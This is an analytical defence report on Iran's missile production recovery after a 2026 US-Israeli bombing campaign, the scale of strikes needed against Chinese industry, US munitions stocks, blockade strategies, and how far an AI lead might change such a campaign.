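A shortage of launchers limits how fast Iran can fire its missiles, even if its depots are full, but does not limit how many it can produce. Carbon fibre seems a better industrial target than steel because Iran has struggled to become self-sufficient in it. A missile programme uses only a small part of a country's steel, so the government can take what it needs from civilian industry.

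### The damage claims

Defense Secretary Hegseth announced on 8 April that American forces had "finished completely destroying" Iran's defence industrial base. He said Iran could no longer build missiles, launchers or drones, and that rebuilding would take decades (Lopez, 2026, *Epic Fury quelled for now, objectives accomplished, U.S. forces remain ready*).

General Caine gave narrower figures at the same briefing. He said the two countries had attacked about 90 percent of Iran's weapons factories and struck every factory that made Shahed attack drones. But he also said over 80 percent of missile facilities were "gone", along with Iran's capacity to make solid-fuel motors. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that some analysts thought it too soon to know the full damage.

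In May, Cooper said in a written statement that over 85 percent of Iran's missile, drone and naval industry had been "damaged or destroyed". In his spoken testimony the same day, according to the War Department, he said 90 percent had been "destroyed". These claims are very different, because a damaged factory may need a new roof or a new production line. News reports on Russian refineries in 2025 also blurred the difference between damaged and destroyed.

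Outside analysts could check little of this at first. Commercial satellite firms withheld images of the Middle East until a few months before October, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Iranian Missile Production Infrastructure after Epic Fury* (2026).

Evidence of recovery began to appear in August, when The Jerusalem Post reported that officials in Israel's military and its intelligence service, the Mossad, were shocked by how fast Iran was rebuilding. The newspaper said it had confirmed that Iran was producing new weapons again. The Israeli military replied that it had reduced Iran's ability to rebuild at its prewar scale and pace, but declined to give figures. In September, *Iran has resumed ballistic missile production, report says* (The National, 2026) cited another report that production had resumed.

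In October, Western officials told Bloomberg that Iran could still make missiles and drones. *Iran rebuilds missile and drone factories, replenishes arsenal despite US-Israeli strikes* (Ben Ari, 2026) reports that the White House rejected this. Hegseth had repeated his claim of total destruction on 30 September.

The most specific estimate came on 10 November, when a Western official told Bloomberg that Iran was making up to 50 ballistic missiles a month, roughly half its prewar rate, according to Croucher's *How Iran can still build missiles* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce 50 ballistic missiles a month, despite US-Israeli strikes* describes the same figure as Iran's production capacity, in which case actual output may be lower. The estimate comes from one unnamed official, but satellite images are consistent with it. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Satellite Images Reveal New Construction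 Near Iran Missile Sites* (2026) reports digging and new buildings in November near Shahroud and another major missile base.

### Half of what?

Estimates of Iran's prewar missile production vary so widely that an output of 50 missiles a month could mean a full recovery or a drop of nearly 80 percent from the prewar rate.

| Estimate | Missiles a month | 50 a month as a share |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence official, June 2025 | 50 | 100% |
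| Rubio, March 2026 | Over 100 | Under 50% |
| Parkin, 2025 | 136–217 | 23–37% |
| Israeli intelligence, 2025 | 240 | 21% |

Parkin has a good explanation for why the figures differ. The American figure was probably an estimate of actual output in 2025, while the Israeli one was a projection that included new casting pits at Shahroud. His own figures are for capacity. Rubio's figure is probably the best baseline, because it is closest in time to the 2026 war and is consistent with the Western official's "half".

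Cooper's 85 percent and the Western official's 50 missiles a month could both be right. Suppose Iran had the capacity to make 217 missiles a month before the war but was making only about 100. Losing 85 percent of the 217 would leave 33 a month, and Iran could build the other 17 from stocks of finished parts. This is only a rough check, because Cooper's percentage also covers drones and ships. Hegseth's claim that Iran could no longer build missiles cannot be reconciled with the official's figure.

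The campaign still reduced Iran's missile production substantially. At 100 a month, Iran would have built about 900 missiles between the start of the war and the end of November. It built at most 450, since production was no more than 50 a month. The campaign therefore prevented Iran from building at least 450 missiles, and probably more, because production must have been lower during the bombing. The reduction would also be larger if Iran had been about to expand production. Before the June 2025 war, Israel expected Iran to have 8,000 to 10,000 missiles within two or three years, according to FDD's *Evaluating the Damage to Iran's Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026).

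FDD, a Washington institute that favours a hard line on Iran, argues that the damage to production may matter more than the missiles destroyed. Its figures give this some support, since replacing the 2,200 to 2,400 missiles Iran fired between 2024 and 2026 would take nearly four years at 50 a month.

But the missiles Iran already has matter more for the next round of fighting. In November, American officials estimated with low confidence that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 left. In April, an Israeli air force official had put the number at just over 1,000. New production can't explain most of that difference, since seven months at 50 a month adds only 350. The Israeli figure covered only missiles that could reach Israel, and Iran has also dug out missiles that the bombing had buried.

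### Old parts and new factories

Lamson thinks Iran could assemble hundreds or even thousands of missiles and drones from parts it finished before the war. He does not count this as reconstitution, which requires Iran to rebuild the plants and supply chains that make the parts. Unless it does so, Iran cannot keep up production for long or develop better missiles. He suspects that Iranian boasts of continued production mostly refer to this kind of assembly.

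The output figure alone can't show whether Iran is making new parts or assembling missiles from old stock. Missiles assembled from old stock are as dangerous as new ones, but Iran can build them only until the parts run out. If it had parts for 500 missiles, it could assemble 50 a month for ten months without casting a new motor. Production would then drop sharply in early 2027, depending on when assembly began. If output holds steady well beyond that, Iran has probably rebuilt more of its industry than Lamson expects.

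Iran may also get missiles from underground sites. CSIS's *Preventing Iran's Military Reconstitution* notes that much of Iran's missile manufacturing and storage is in hardened underground facilities, where the extent of the damage is not publicly known. Bombing collapsed the entrances to many depots, but crews with bulldozers reopened them faster than Israel expected. Reopening the depots restored Iran's access to existing missiles but did not show that it could make new ones.

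RealClearDefense's *Is Iran Rebuilding Its Ballistic Missile Production Capacity?* (2026) considers two explanations for renewed production. Iran may have rebuilt surface plants such as Khojir and Shahroud, or duplicated them deep underground. There was no significant public evidence for either in August. The construction seen in November makes some rebuilding on the surface more likely, but doesn't rule out underground production. Defense One (2026) reported that Cooper asked Congress in May for more investment against deeply buried targets because "everybody is going underground".

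Drones are easier to protect and replace. According to leaked documents from an Iranian defence company, every drone plant has two replacement sites. If so, Iran could still have somewhere to build drones even if Caine is right that American and Israeli forces struck every drone factory. The Washington Institute describes how Iran rebuilt drone production in dispersed workshops after June 2025, using Chinese batteries and fibre-optic cable. It later estimated that Iran could again sustain mass drone attacks within six to twelve months if nobody disrupted this network. An Iranian general claimed that production rose tenfold after the June 2025 war, but he had reason to exaggerate.

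### The supply lines

Iran assembles its own missiles but buys many of the chemicals, electronics and machine tools abroad. In the supply chains Croucher describes, a manufacturer sells to a distributor, which sells to a front company in a place such as Hong Kong, Turkey or the United Arab Emirates. A shipping agent may relabel the goods before an Iranian buyer passes them to a missile plant. Payments often take a separate route, and the manufacturer may not know where its product went.

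American sanctions and court records show what moves along these routes. The US Treasury said one network had bought hundreds of tons of propellant ingredients since 2023. In June 2025 the Treasury blocked a ship carrying a machine tool for making gyroscopes, which missiles use for guidance. These cases show what Iran wanted and sometimes obtained, but give little idea of how much got through unnoticed.

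The Emirates were the main hub for re-exports to Iran. CSIS found that 95 percent of their direct non-oil exports to Iran in 2024 were goods from other countries. Iran will probably lose much of this trade because it fired more than 2,800 missiles and drones at the Emirates between February and May 2026. CSIS expects Iran to rely more on Pakistan, the Caspian Sea and direct purchases from China. Pakistan reportedly authorised the re-export of goods to Iran through its territory in April.

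China makes over a third of the world's machine tools, and most of the tools Iran needs don't have to be the best available. CSIS sees one weak point in this supply, which is that many Chinese machine tools use controllers from Fanuc of Japan or Siemens of Germany. Those two companies supply the controllers for at least 70 percent of the world's machine tools. Japan and the European Union could regulate the controllers all the way to their final users, as the United States does with its own exports, but their present rules generally cover only the first export.

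### Repeated attacks and the blockade

About eight months passed between rounds of strikes, long enough for Iran to recover from the first round and to rebuild its arsenal after the second. The Allies, by contrast, attacked the Leuna fuel works 22 times in a year. According to Lamson, the United States and Israel halted their attacks on Iran's missile and drone industries in April 2026. American forces struck other Iranian targets that summer, including barracks and launchers.

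The third round clearly did more damage than the first two, but the extra delay it caused was much smaller than the 26-fold increase in targets would suggest. Smaller attacks every two or three months, aimed at whatever Iran had just repaired, would probably have kept production lower than one huge attack followed by a long pause. But they would have required the attackers to keep fighting, with continued risks to Gulf shipping and their own missile stocks. Control of the air made repeated attacks possible, but Trump promised in October not to attack Iran before the November elections.

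The United States has meanwhile tried to cut off Iran's trade with a naval blockade, which it imposed in April, lifted in June under an interim deal and reimposed in July (Gambrell, *US, Iran ceasefire unravels*, 2026). The United States says that by December the blockade had cut Iran's crude exports to nearly zero and cost the country more than $33 billion (International Business Times, *Trump's 'Ironclad' Blockade Has Cost Iran Over $33 Billion, U.S. Says*, 2026).

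That is a severe loss of revenue, but it did not stop Iran from making missiles. Iran can also protect its missile programme by cutting other spending. The blockade may have slowed recovery by making parts harder to buy, but no published evidence separates this effect from that of the bombing.

A missile industry is harder to blockade than a whole economy. Japan needed millions of tons of coal and ore, which only ships could bring. Kasapoğlu estimates that 1,000 tons of sodium perchlorate, which Iran uses to make its oxidiser, is enough for about 260 medium-range missiles. To make 50 missiles a month, Iran would need about 190 tons a month, or roughly ten 20-ton lorry-loads. American warships can stop a cargo ship bound for an Iranian port, but they can't stop lorries from Pakistan or enter the Caspian.

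Cooper warned in May that the campaign's results would not be permanent and that Iran's recovery would depend largely on whether outside supply was stopped. Even stopping that supply might not keep Iran's arsenal small if Iran can import complete weapons. A Western official told Bloomberg in October that Russia was supplying Iran with missiles.

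## How large would an attack on China's industry have to be?

American strategists who ask whether attacks could cancel a rival's industrial lead usually have China in mind. The United States and Israel controlled the sky over Iran when they bombed it, and seven months later Iran was making about half as many missiles as before. China has far stronger air defences than Iran and a manufacturing sector dozens of times as large.

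### Half a million enterprises

China accounted for 29 percent of world manufacturing in 2023, almost 12 percentage points more than the United States, according to United Nations data in Voronoi's *China Is the World's Manufacturing Superpower*. Yijin Solution, a manufacturer that compiles official statistics, puts China's share for 2025 at 28 to 30 percent. Tobin (2025), in testimony to a US congressional commission, gave a much wider gap for 2020, with China at 35 percent and the United States at 12 percent. Those are shares of gross output, which counts steel when the mill sells it and again as part of the finished car. The figures from the first two sources are a better measure of size because they count only the value each factory adds.

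China's lead is wider in goods that resemble weapons. Its shipyards build more than half of the world's merchant tonnage, while American yards build about 0.1 percent. Chinese firms probably make over 70 percent of the world's commercial drones. Factories in China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with 32,200 in the United States, according to RUSI's *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*. The same commentary repeats an estimate that China's civilian drone factories could make nearly a billion armed drones a year. The estimate is hard to believe because it is 250 times what Ukraine built in 2025, but even a hundredth of that number would be more than twice Ukraine's output.

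About 500,000 Chinese industrial enterprises have annual revenue above 20 million yuan (roughly $2.8 million), and official counts leave out the smaller ones. Most manufacturing is near the coast, around Shanghai, Shenzhen and the Bohai Sea, as are the big naval shipyards. Many other arms plants are far inland, partly because of the Third Front, Mao's campaign to build industry in the interior. China builds fighters in Chengdu and Shenyang, bombers in Xi'an and tanks in Baotou. Shanghai is about 820 km from Okinawa, the nearest large American base, and Chengdu is over 2,300 km from it.

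China's arms industry is hard to separate from its civilian industry. Chinese law requires the two to develop together, a policy called military-civil fusion, and many commercial robot and drone makers already supply the army. Cheung (2025) lists robotics programmes in coastal provinces such as Jiangsu and Zhejiang, and in inland Chongqing and Anhui. If an attacker destroyed a drone plant, the government could turn to another firm that makes similar products. *The Arsenal of Democracy* (Freymann and Halem, 2025) reports that China has also deliberately built spare capacity into its missile industry.

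### The arithmetic

The number of weapons needed to hit a set of plants once is:

weapons = sites × aim points per site × weapons per aim point ÷ share of weapons that arrive

Suppose an attacker picks 1,000 sites, or 0.2 percent of China's larger enterprises. Each site has 5 aim points (individual buildings or pieces of equipment to hit), each aim point takes 1.5 weapons, and half the weapons get through. The attacker then needs 1,000 × 5 × 1.5 ÷ 0.5 = 15,000 weapons. If crews repair the plants in three months, the attacker has to repeat the attack every three months, which takes 60,000 weapons a year, or about 164 a day.

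| Invented case | Weapons for one round | Weapons a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 sites, half arrive, repairs take 3 months | 15,000 | 60,000 |
| Same, but a quarter arrive | 30,000 | 120,000 |
| Same as the first, but repairs take a year | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| 100 sites, half arrive, repairs take 3 months | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| 100 sites, half arrive, repairs take a year | 1,500 | 1,500 |

None of these inputs is an estimate for China. Five aim points is probably too few for a large plant, given that Israel counted over 2,600 missile and industrial targets in Iran. But an attacker would not have to hit every site again if some never reopened. The total depends most on the number of sites and the repair time, so an attacker can greatly reduce it only by finding a few plants that take a long time to fix.

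### American missiles after the Iran war

The United States has two main long-range missiles for attacking land targets. Ships and submarines fire the Tomahawk, which has a range of around 1,000 miles. Aircraft launch the stealthy JASSM. American forces used over 1,000 Tomahawks and about 1,100 JASSMs in the 39-day campaign against Iran, according to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*.

| | Tomahawk | JASSM |
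|---|---|---|
| Stock before the war | Over 3,100 | About 3,300 |
| Used against Iran by April 2026 | Over 1,000 | About 1,100 |
| Left after the campaign | About 2,000 | About 2,200 |
| Recent production or orders a year | Under 200 | Nearly 500 |

The prewar Tomahawk figure comes from Small Wars Journal's *The U.S. Munitions Problem* (2026). The JASSM figure is an inference from CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*, which found that the war used about a third of the stock. That figure may be too high, because Freymann and Halem put the total below 3,000. All these numbers are estimates because American stocks are secret.

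The 4,200 missiles left after the campaign are 28 percent of the number required for the first round of the hypothetical attack. They could hit 280 of the 1,000 sites once, leaving none for Chinese airfields, ports or headquarters. Yearly production of about 700 missiles is just over 1 percent of the 60,000 needed to keep all the plants shut down.

More money would help, but slowly. At $2.6 million each, 60,000 missiles would cost $156 billion, about a tenth of the $1.5 trillion defence budget that the Trump administration has requested for 2027. The Navy has asked for 785 Tomahawks in that budget. Park, who argues in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* that the problem is now time rather than money, expects the first of them in March 2030 and a return to the prewar stock late that year. JASSM stocks should recover within about a year. The maker of the Tomahawk aims to raise its capacity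 to over 1,000 a year. With JASSM orders at their recent rate, that would give roughly 1,500 long-range missiles a year, enough only for the smallest case in the table of invented attacks.

Firing the missiles is a separate problem. A destroyer or cruiser typically carries between 10 and 61 Tomahawks and has to return to port to reload. A converted ballistic missile submarine carries the most, up to 154. Firing 164 missiles a day for a year would use more than one of these submarine loads each day.

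### Bombs and cheap drones

The United States does have large numbers of cheaper bombs. A guided bomb that delivers the same 1,000-pound payload as a JASSM costs less than $100,000. American forces used mostly short-range weapons like these against Iran once they had broken its air defences. They struck over 13,000 targets in all, and their 2,100 long-range missiles could have hit at most about one in six of these. But aircraft have to fly close to their targets to drop such bombs. *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows* (Fletcher, 2026) reports a CSIS warning that American forces may have to fall back on weapons with ranges under 300 miles. Against China, that would mean sending aircraft through largely intact air defences.

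Long-range attack drones look more promising because they cost so little. The American LUCAS, a copy of Iran's Shahed-136, costs $35,000. CSIS gives it a range of about 500 miles (800 km) and a 40-pound (18 kg) warhead. *Out of Ammo*, a Council on Foreign Relations report (Doshi, Dumbacher et al., 2026), gives a range of about 2,000 km and a payload of 50 to 150 kg, but those figures seem to be for the larger Iranian drone. If CSIS is right, a LUCAS launched from Okinawa would fall just short of Shanghai.

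A warhead one twenty-fifth the size does the same damage out to only about a third of the distance, so each aim point would take more drones than missiles. Suppose each aim point takes five hits and a tenth of the drones arrive, as one Ukrainian manufacturer reported for its own drones. Hitting the 1,000 sites once would then take 250,000 drones. Keeping them out of operation would take a million a year and cost $35 billion, much less than the missile campaign. A million drones a year is nearly eight times the rate at which Ukraine was launching long-range drones in August 2026, and 20 times the number of Shaheds that Russia fired in 2025.

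The United States is nowhere near such numbers. By mid-2026 the Pentagon had received fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 systems ordered under its drone initiative, according to RUSI. Doshi and colleagues found in August that over 90 percent of the money Congress had set aside for cheap precise weapons was still unspent. They argue that buying such weapons in bulk is the most viable way to deter China in the next two years. They think submarines, fighters and expensive missiles remain useful but can't provide enough combat power on their own in that time. Their proposal is mainly about sinking ships, shooting down aircraft and finding targets around Taiwan, which is a much smaller task than bombing Chinese industry.

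### A circular plan

A state would attack China's factories to make up for having fewer of its own. But a sustained attack would take tens of thousands of missiles or hundreds of thousands of drones a year, and a state that could build that many would already have overcome most of that disadvantage. With 60,000 long-range missiles a year, the United States could sink an invasion fleet many times over without attacking any factories.

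Distance makes this worse, because the attacker needs bases, ships or aircraft within range, and China has thousands of missiles that can hit them. The interceptors that protect the bases come from the same strained industry. The Heritage Foundation's *Theater Missile Defense Inventory* estimates that the United States has less than a tenth of the interceptors it would need for a long war with China. By August 2026 it had fewer than 830 Patriot interceptors left, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026).

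The drones would also depend on Chinese parts. China makes 90 to 98 percent of the permanent magnets used in drone motors, and since 2025 it has tightened export controls on the rare earths that go into these magnets. An American drone programme big enough for this campaign would need another source of magnets first.

One weakness of the circularity argument is that an attacker only has to do damage faster than crews can repair it, which doesn't require matching its rival's output. Ukraine has a much smaller economy than Russia and still cut Russian refining by about 40 percent. The missiles would cost $156 billion, about 3 percent of the $4.8 trillion in value that Chinese manufacturing added in 2023. A smaller producer could therefore win if it had the right weapons in mass production before the war. But Ukraine's best results came against refineries rather than arms plants, and Ukraine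 borders Russia, has foreign money and buys Chinese components. Of these three advantages, the United States would have only money in a war with China.

### Looking for a shortcut

An attacker could manage with a smaller attack by finding bottlenecks. The usual candidates in China are electric power, ports, refineries, imported oil and imported chip-making tools. The table shows whether each meets the five conditions for a bottleneck.

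| Target | Few sites | Hard to replace | Slow to repair | Small stocks | Forces need it at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Ports | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Refineries | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Imported oil | Yes, at sea | Partly | Does not apply | No | Yes |
| Chip-making tools | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Factories can store very little electricity, so a blackout stops them immediately. But China has over 1,000 coal-fired power stations as well as dams, reactors, and wind and solar farms, and in 2024 it added 429 gigawatts of capacity, about an eighth of its year-end total. If power ran short, the government could cut off homes and aluminium smelters before arms plants. Ukraine's arms production has grown through years of Russian attacks on a much smaller grid, which suggests that a larger campaign against China's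 grid might also fail to reduce arms production.

China's largest ports are few and impossible to hide. Damaging them would hurt trade badly, but arms plants get most of their supplies domestically. China also makes most of the world's port cranes, so it would not have to import replacements. Naval shipyards are a better target because their docks take a long time to rebuild, though the effect would come late because a large warship takes years to build.

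China's refineries are less attractive targets than Ukraine's campaign against Russia makes them look, because China has nearly three times Russia's refining capacity and left about a quarter of it idle in 2024. An attacker would have to destroy a lot of capacity before output fell at all, and China's armed forces would then have first claim on the remaining fuel.

China imports over 70 percent of its oil, mostly by sea. Cutting off those shipments would hurt it, but slowly. In 2025 it was thought to have more than a billion barrels of crude in storage, about three months of imports. It also pumps over 4 million barrels a day at home and receives more by pipeline from Russia and Kazakhstan. Its armed forces would use only a small part of this supply, so drivers and airlines would run short long before the navy did.

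Chip-making is the closest thing to a bottleneck in China's industry. Only a few plants in China make advanced chips, and they rely on foreign machines that Chinese firms can't yet match. Smoke or shock could shut such a plant for years, as may have happened at the Kremniy El works in Bryansk. But most weapons use older chips, which many plants make and arms firms can stockpile, so missile production might not fall for a year or more. Export controls can also stop new machines from arriving, without an attack.

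China also still relies on Japan and Germany for many precision robot gears, motors and screws, according to The Wire China. Cheung reports that Japanese and European firms supplied about 90 percent of planetary roller screws in 2022. An embargo on these parts would slow the building of new robots, but the 2 million already in Chinese factories would keep working.

Specialised arms plants may be better targets than any of these. Only a handful of firms make rocket motors in the United States, which Freymann and Halem treat as a serious weakness. If Chinese missile makers depended on equally few plants, an attack on 100 sites might do more than an attack on the power grid. Those plants' spare capacity is not publicly known. Allied and Israeli planners both misjudged bottlenecks they had studied closely.

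### Strikes on the mainland or a distant blockade

American strategists have argued about this choice since 2010, when the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington defence institute, published a concept called AirSea Battle. It proposed early strikes on radars, command posts and missile launchers in mainland China, so that American ships and aircraft could operate nearby. Factories were not the main targets. For a long war, the concept relied on a distant blockade and on producing more precision weapons at home.

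Elbridge Colby, who later became the Pentagon's head of policy, defended AirSea Battle in 2013 by arguing that the United States had to be able to defeat Chinese forces in the western Pacific. This is a good argument for hitting a missile launcher that is about to fire, but not for hitting a factory whose missiles will arrive next year.

In 2012, T. X. Hammes, a retired Marine colonel at the National Defense University, proposed an alternative called offshore control. American forces would defend allies, sink Chinese ships near the coast and stop China's seaborne trade at distant straits, but stay out of Chinese airspace. Hammes accepted that the war would be long, but he wanted to lower the risk of nuclear escalation and give China's leaders a way to end the war without humiliation.

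Sean Mirski concluded in 2013 that a blockade of China was feasible, but only in a long war and with help from China's neighbours, above all Russia. Russia is much less likely to help now that it depends on Chinese components for its war in Ukraine. Gabriel Collins, an energy analyst, argued in 2018 that an oil blockade was tempting but strategically flawed, partly because China could ration fuel and draw on its stocks.

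A blockade has a large advantage for a state that is short of missiles, because it needs few expensive ones. Warships can stop merchant ships thousands of kilometres from China, beyond the range of most Chinese weapons. But a blockade is much better at cutting revenue than at cutting arms production. China imports most of its iron ore, but it makes over half of the world's steel and uses a tiny share of that for weapons, so enough could remain for them even if steel output fell sharply. The American blockade of Iran has nearly ended Iran's oil exports without stopping its missile production, and China has more neighbours to trade with and far more industry.

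The blockade of Japan in the Second World War is the best precedent in favour of attacking China's industry. It severely cut Japan's arms production, but only after about two years, and Japan had little iron ore or oil of its own and no friendly neighbour to supply them.

### Short wars and long wars

Destroying factories has little effect in a short war. Suppose a country has 4,000 missiles and makes 100 a month. If an attacker destroyed every missile plant on the first day of a two-month war, the country would have 200 fewer missiles to use, a loss of under 5 percent of its total supply. In a three-year war it would have 3,600 fewer, a loss of nearly half. Both figures overstate the loss, because workshops elsewhere could still assemble missiles from finished parts.

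A war over Taiwan could be short. Freymann and Halem think that a heavy enough defeat in the first days or weeks might lead one side to give up, and that the United States could run out of key missiles within weeks. Each missile fired at a factory would leave one fewer for airfields and ports full of landing ships. Before the war with Iran, CNAS, a Washington defence institute, had already judged American stocks of precision weapons too small even to blunt an invasion (CNAS 2023).

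If neither side gives up, production starts to matter more than stocks. Tobin argues that China could then out-produce the United States, and the figures for ships, drones and robots support this. Attacks on Chinese industry would do much more good at that point than in the opening weeks, but the United States would already have fired most of its long-range missiles. CSIS estimates that new ones take about 52 months from the budget request to full delivery. Wartime urgency would shorten that, but probably not to a few months.

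## What would a lead in AI add to such an attack?

A sustained attack on Chinese industry would take far more missiles or drones than the United States can build soon. A state with much better AI than its rival might hope to need fewer by choosing better targets, building weapons that hit more often, or attacking through software, which would take hardly any weapons.

### The case for a decisive lead

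In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, argues that a lead in AI would win wars. He expects AI systems to take over AI research and then go from roughly human level to far beyond it, perhaps in less than a year. He predicts that vast numbers of automated scientists would then work on weapons and make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

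Aschenbrenner's comparison is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 31 tanks and 292 people, while Iraq lost over 3,000 tanks and between 20,000 and 50,000 people. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI much more capable than any human) could be just as decisive, and that "mere months" might suffice if AI improves fast enough. The country in the lead could not build much in a few months, so for that case he relies on hacking that shuts down the rival's armed forces, small drone swarms that threaten its leaders, and biological weapons.

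*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning behind this view, which it calls the dominance doctrine. According to the doctrine, AI that does AI research widens its owner's lead, because each improvement speeds up the next. The owner uses this lead to build new weapons and automated industry until it has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it can impose its will on all others. It can then disarm its rivals, or threaten to, with little harm to itself. Other experts reject parts of this reasoning. Some expect people to lose control of such systems, and others expect AI to take over much human work without giving any state weapons that beat everyone else's. The paper classifies these views but does not test them.

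If the dominance doctrine is entirely right, attacks on factories hardly matter, because a leader that can disable an army directly doesn't need to cut off its supply of shells. Attacking industry makes sense only if the doctrine is partly right, so that the leader has clearly better AI but still faces a rival that can fight back and makes more weapons.

### Designs still have to be built

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang take seriously the idea that AI could design superweapons, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. But they note that if a superintelligence drew up plans for a complete missile defence, the speed of building it might still depend on the country's existing industry.

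The Gulf War supports their point better than Aschenbrenner's. The coalition already had stealth aircraft and guided bombs, which the United States had spent years building with an economy many times the size of Iraq's. The war showed that better weapons can beat a larger number of worse ones. It is weak evidence of how a country with better designs but fewer factories would fare. Aschenbrenner's other example is Iran's attack on Israel with about 300 missiles, 99 percent of which the defenders reportedly stopped. The interceptors worked well, but two years later the United States was running out of them.

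Aschenbrenner answers that AI would also run the factories. Robots would build more robots, the leader's economy might grow by tens of percent a year, and the leader could make "billions of drones". American manufacturing was about 59 percent of the size of China's in 2023. If American manufacturing grew by 30 percent a year and China's by 5 percent, it would overtake China's in about two and a half years. A leader whose industry grew that fast would outproduce its adversary without attacking anyone.

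The first robot factories would have to be built by existing industry, though, and China has much more of it. Aschenbrenner writes that "if there's one thing China can do better than the US it's building stuff". By his account, China added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He uses this to argue that China could catch up in AI by building larger computing centres, but it is just as good a reason to expect China to build robot factories faster.

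### How fast did electricity change armies?

Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of Power* (2021) gives a reason to expect delays even in a country with plenty of factories. It studies general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, which keep improving for decades and come to be used in almost every industry. Ding and Dafoe argue that such a technology changes military power slowly, through many separate applications and by raising productivity in the civilian industry that supplies the armed forces. The armed forces that gain most, they argue, are those that can draw on a large civilian industry in that technology.

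Their main evidence is the slow spread of electricity.

| Use of electricity | First military version | Widespread adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Electric firing of naval guns | Early 1870s, British navy | 1914, half the British battle fleet |
| Radio at sea | 1900, British fleet | 1914, a patchy British network |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916–1918 | 1938, German air force |

Besides equipment, militaries needed willing officers and skilled industry to adopt new technology. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, because senior officers feared losing authority over their own ships. Russia's armed forces paid for research, trained scientists and bought electrical equipment, but the country had no leading electrical firms. In 1914 one of the two main Russian armies at the battle of Tannenberg had 25 telephones, and the Germans could read Russian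 marching orders. Russia did much better with submarines, which needed a narrower set of skills.

Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI from the early 2010s. If AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. That now looks too late, partly because American forces were already using AI throughout a major campaign in 2026. Early use does not refute the theory of a long delay, since radio was used in war in 1904, long before most forces had adopted it. But AI can do some of the engineering needed to put it to use, whereas electrification had to wait for schools to train electricians. Ding and Dafoe also cite evidence that such delays have been getting shorter.

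Their theory favours the country with the better industrial base in the new technology itself, including its engineers and infrastructure, not simply the country with more factories. An AI leader may well have the better base, so the theory implies that the leader would benefit more in the end, but probably not within a few months.

### Finding targets

An attacker needs to know which plants supply which others, which of them the enemy can't replace, and whether a plant it hit last month is running again. AI can compare far more trade records, company reports and satellite images than the wartime economists who chose Germany's ball bearings as a target could, so it should be good at mapping suppliers. But these sources rarely show how many months of stock a factory holds or what its engineers would use in place of a lost part or machine. The Allies misjudged this with ball bearings, and Israel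 apparently did with propellant mixers.

AI might also help planners predict what an enemy could substitute for a destroyed target. A planner who thinks the enemy can't make missiles without a certain machine could have an AI system look for another way to make them. If it finds one quickly, the machine is probably a poor target. This would be a much better test than asking managers, who tend to underestimate how well they could adapt.

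Good damage assessment could save a lot of weapons, especially once a campaign has put most plants out of action. When half the plants are down, an attacker that knows which ones are still running needs only half as many weapons as one that picks plants at random. When 90 percent are down, it needs only a tenth as many.

The 2026 war on Iran is the best available test of AI in target selection. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* describes how Palantir's Maven Smart System combined intelligence from hundreds of sources to identify and rank targets. Anthropic's AI model Claude provided a reasoning layer within Maven, and Anduril's Lattice system combined data from sensors. Admiral Cooper said processes that used to take hours or days took seconds with AI. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said threat warnings reached aircrews in two or three seconds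 instead of 20 or 30 minutes.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. After the first day they averaged about 325 a day, a third of the opening rate. Planners had time to prepare the first day's strikes in advance, so the drop doesn't show that they had run short of targets or weapons.

Targets and munitions both ran short later. By July, Cooper had told Washington that the target list was "mostly exhausted", according to an Axios report cited in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). *US military confirms Iran war has led to munitions shortfall* (Al-Monitor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general put the cost of the war up to 30 June at $33.4 billion, two-thirds of it for munitions. Restocking could take up to four years, according to *The Iran war drained U.S. missile stocks needed to deter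 China* (John, 2026).

The shortage varied by weapon. CBS News' *U.S. has used nearly all its stockpile of long-range missiles* cites sources who said in August that almost no long-range missiles were left. That is hard to reconcile with CSIS estimates of about 4,200 Tomahawks and JASSMs remaining in April, unless the sources meant another type of missile. In November, Park's *Munition Inventories* (2026) found that some stocks were in good shape and a few were critically short.

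Iran's arms industry kept working even though the Americans had nearly run out of targets. Croucher reports that Iran's biggest missile plants were still out of action in November, so finding more such targets faster would not have stopped Iran from using stored and imported parts. Knowing where the stored parts were might have helped, if weapons could reach them. The decision to stop bombing the missile industry in April probably mattered more than how fast the Americans found targets or whether they could locate the stored parts, since no targeting system can keep a plant shut without further attacks.

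Speed also multiplies mistakes. On the first day of the war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Pentagon has not released its findings, but news reports cited by O'Connor blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told him that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. An attacker working from old records could also bomb a factory after its machines had been moved, and count it as destroyed.

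### Cheap autonomous weapons

American missiles are "exquisite, expensive, and hard to produce", as Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations told John. AI could let cheap drones replace them in some attacks. A drone that recognises its target by camera can keep going when jamming cuts its radio link or satellite navigation. Drones that coordinate can also overload a defence by arriving together.

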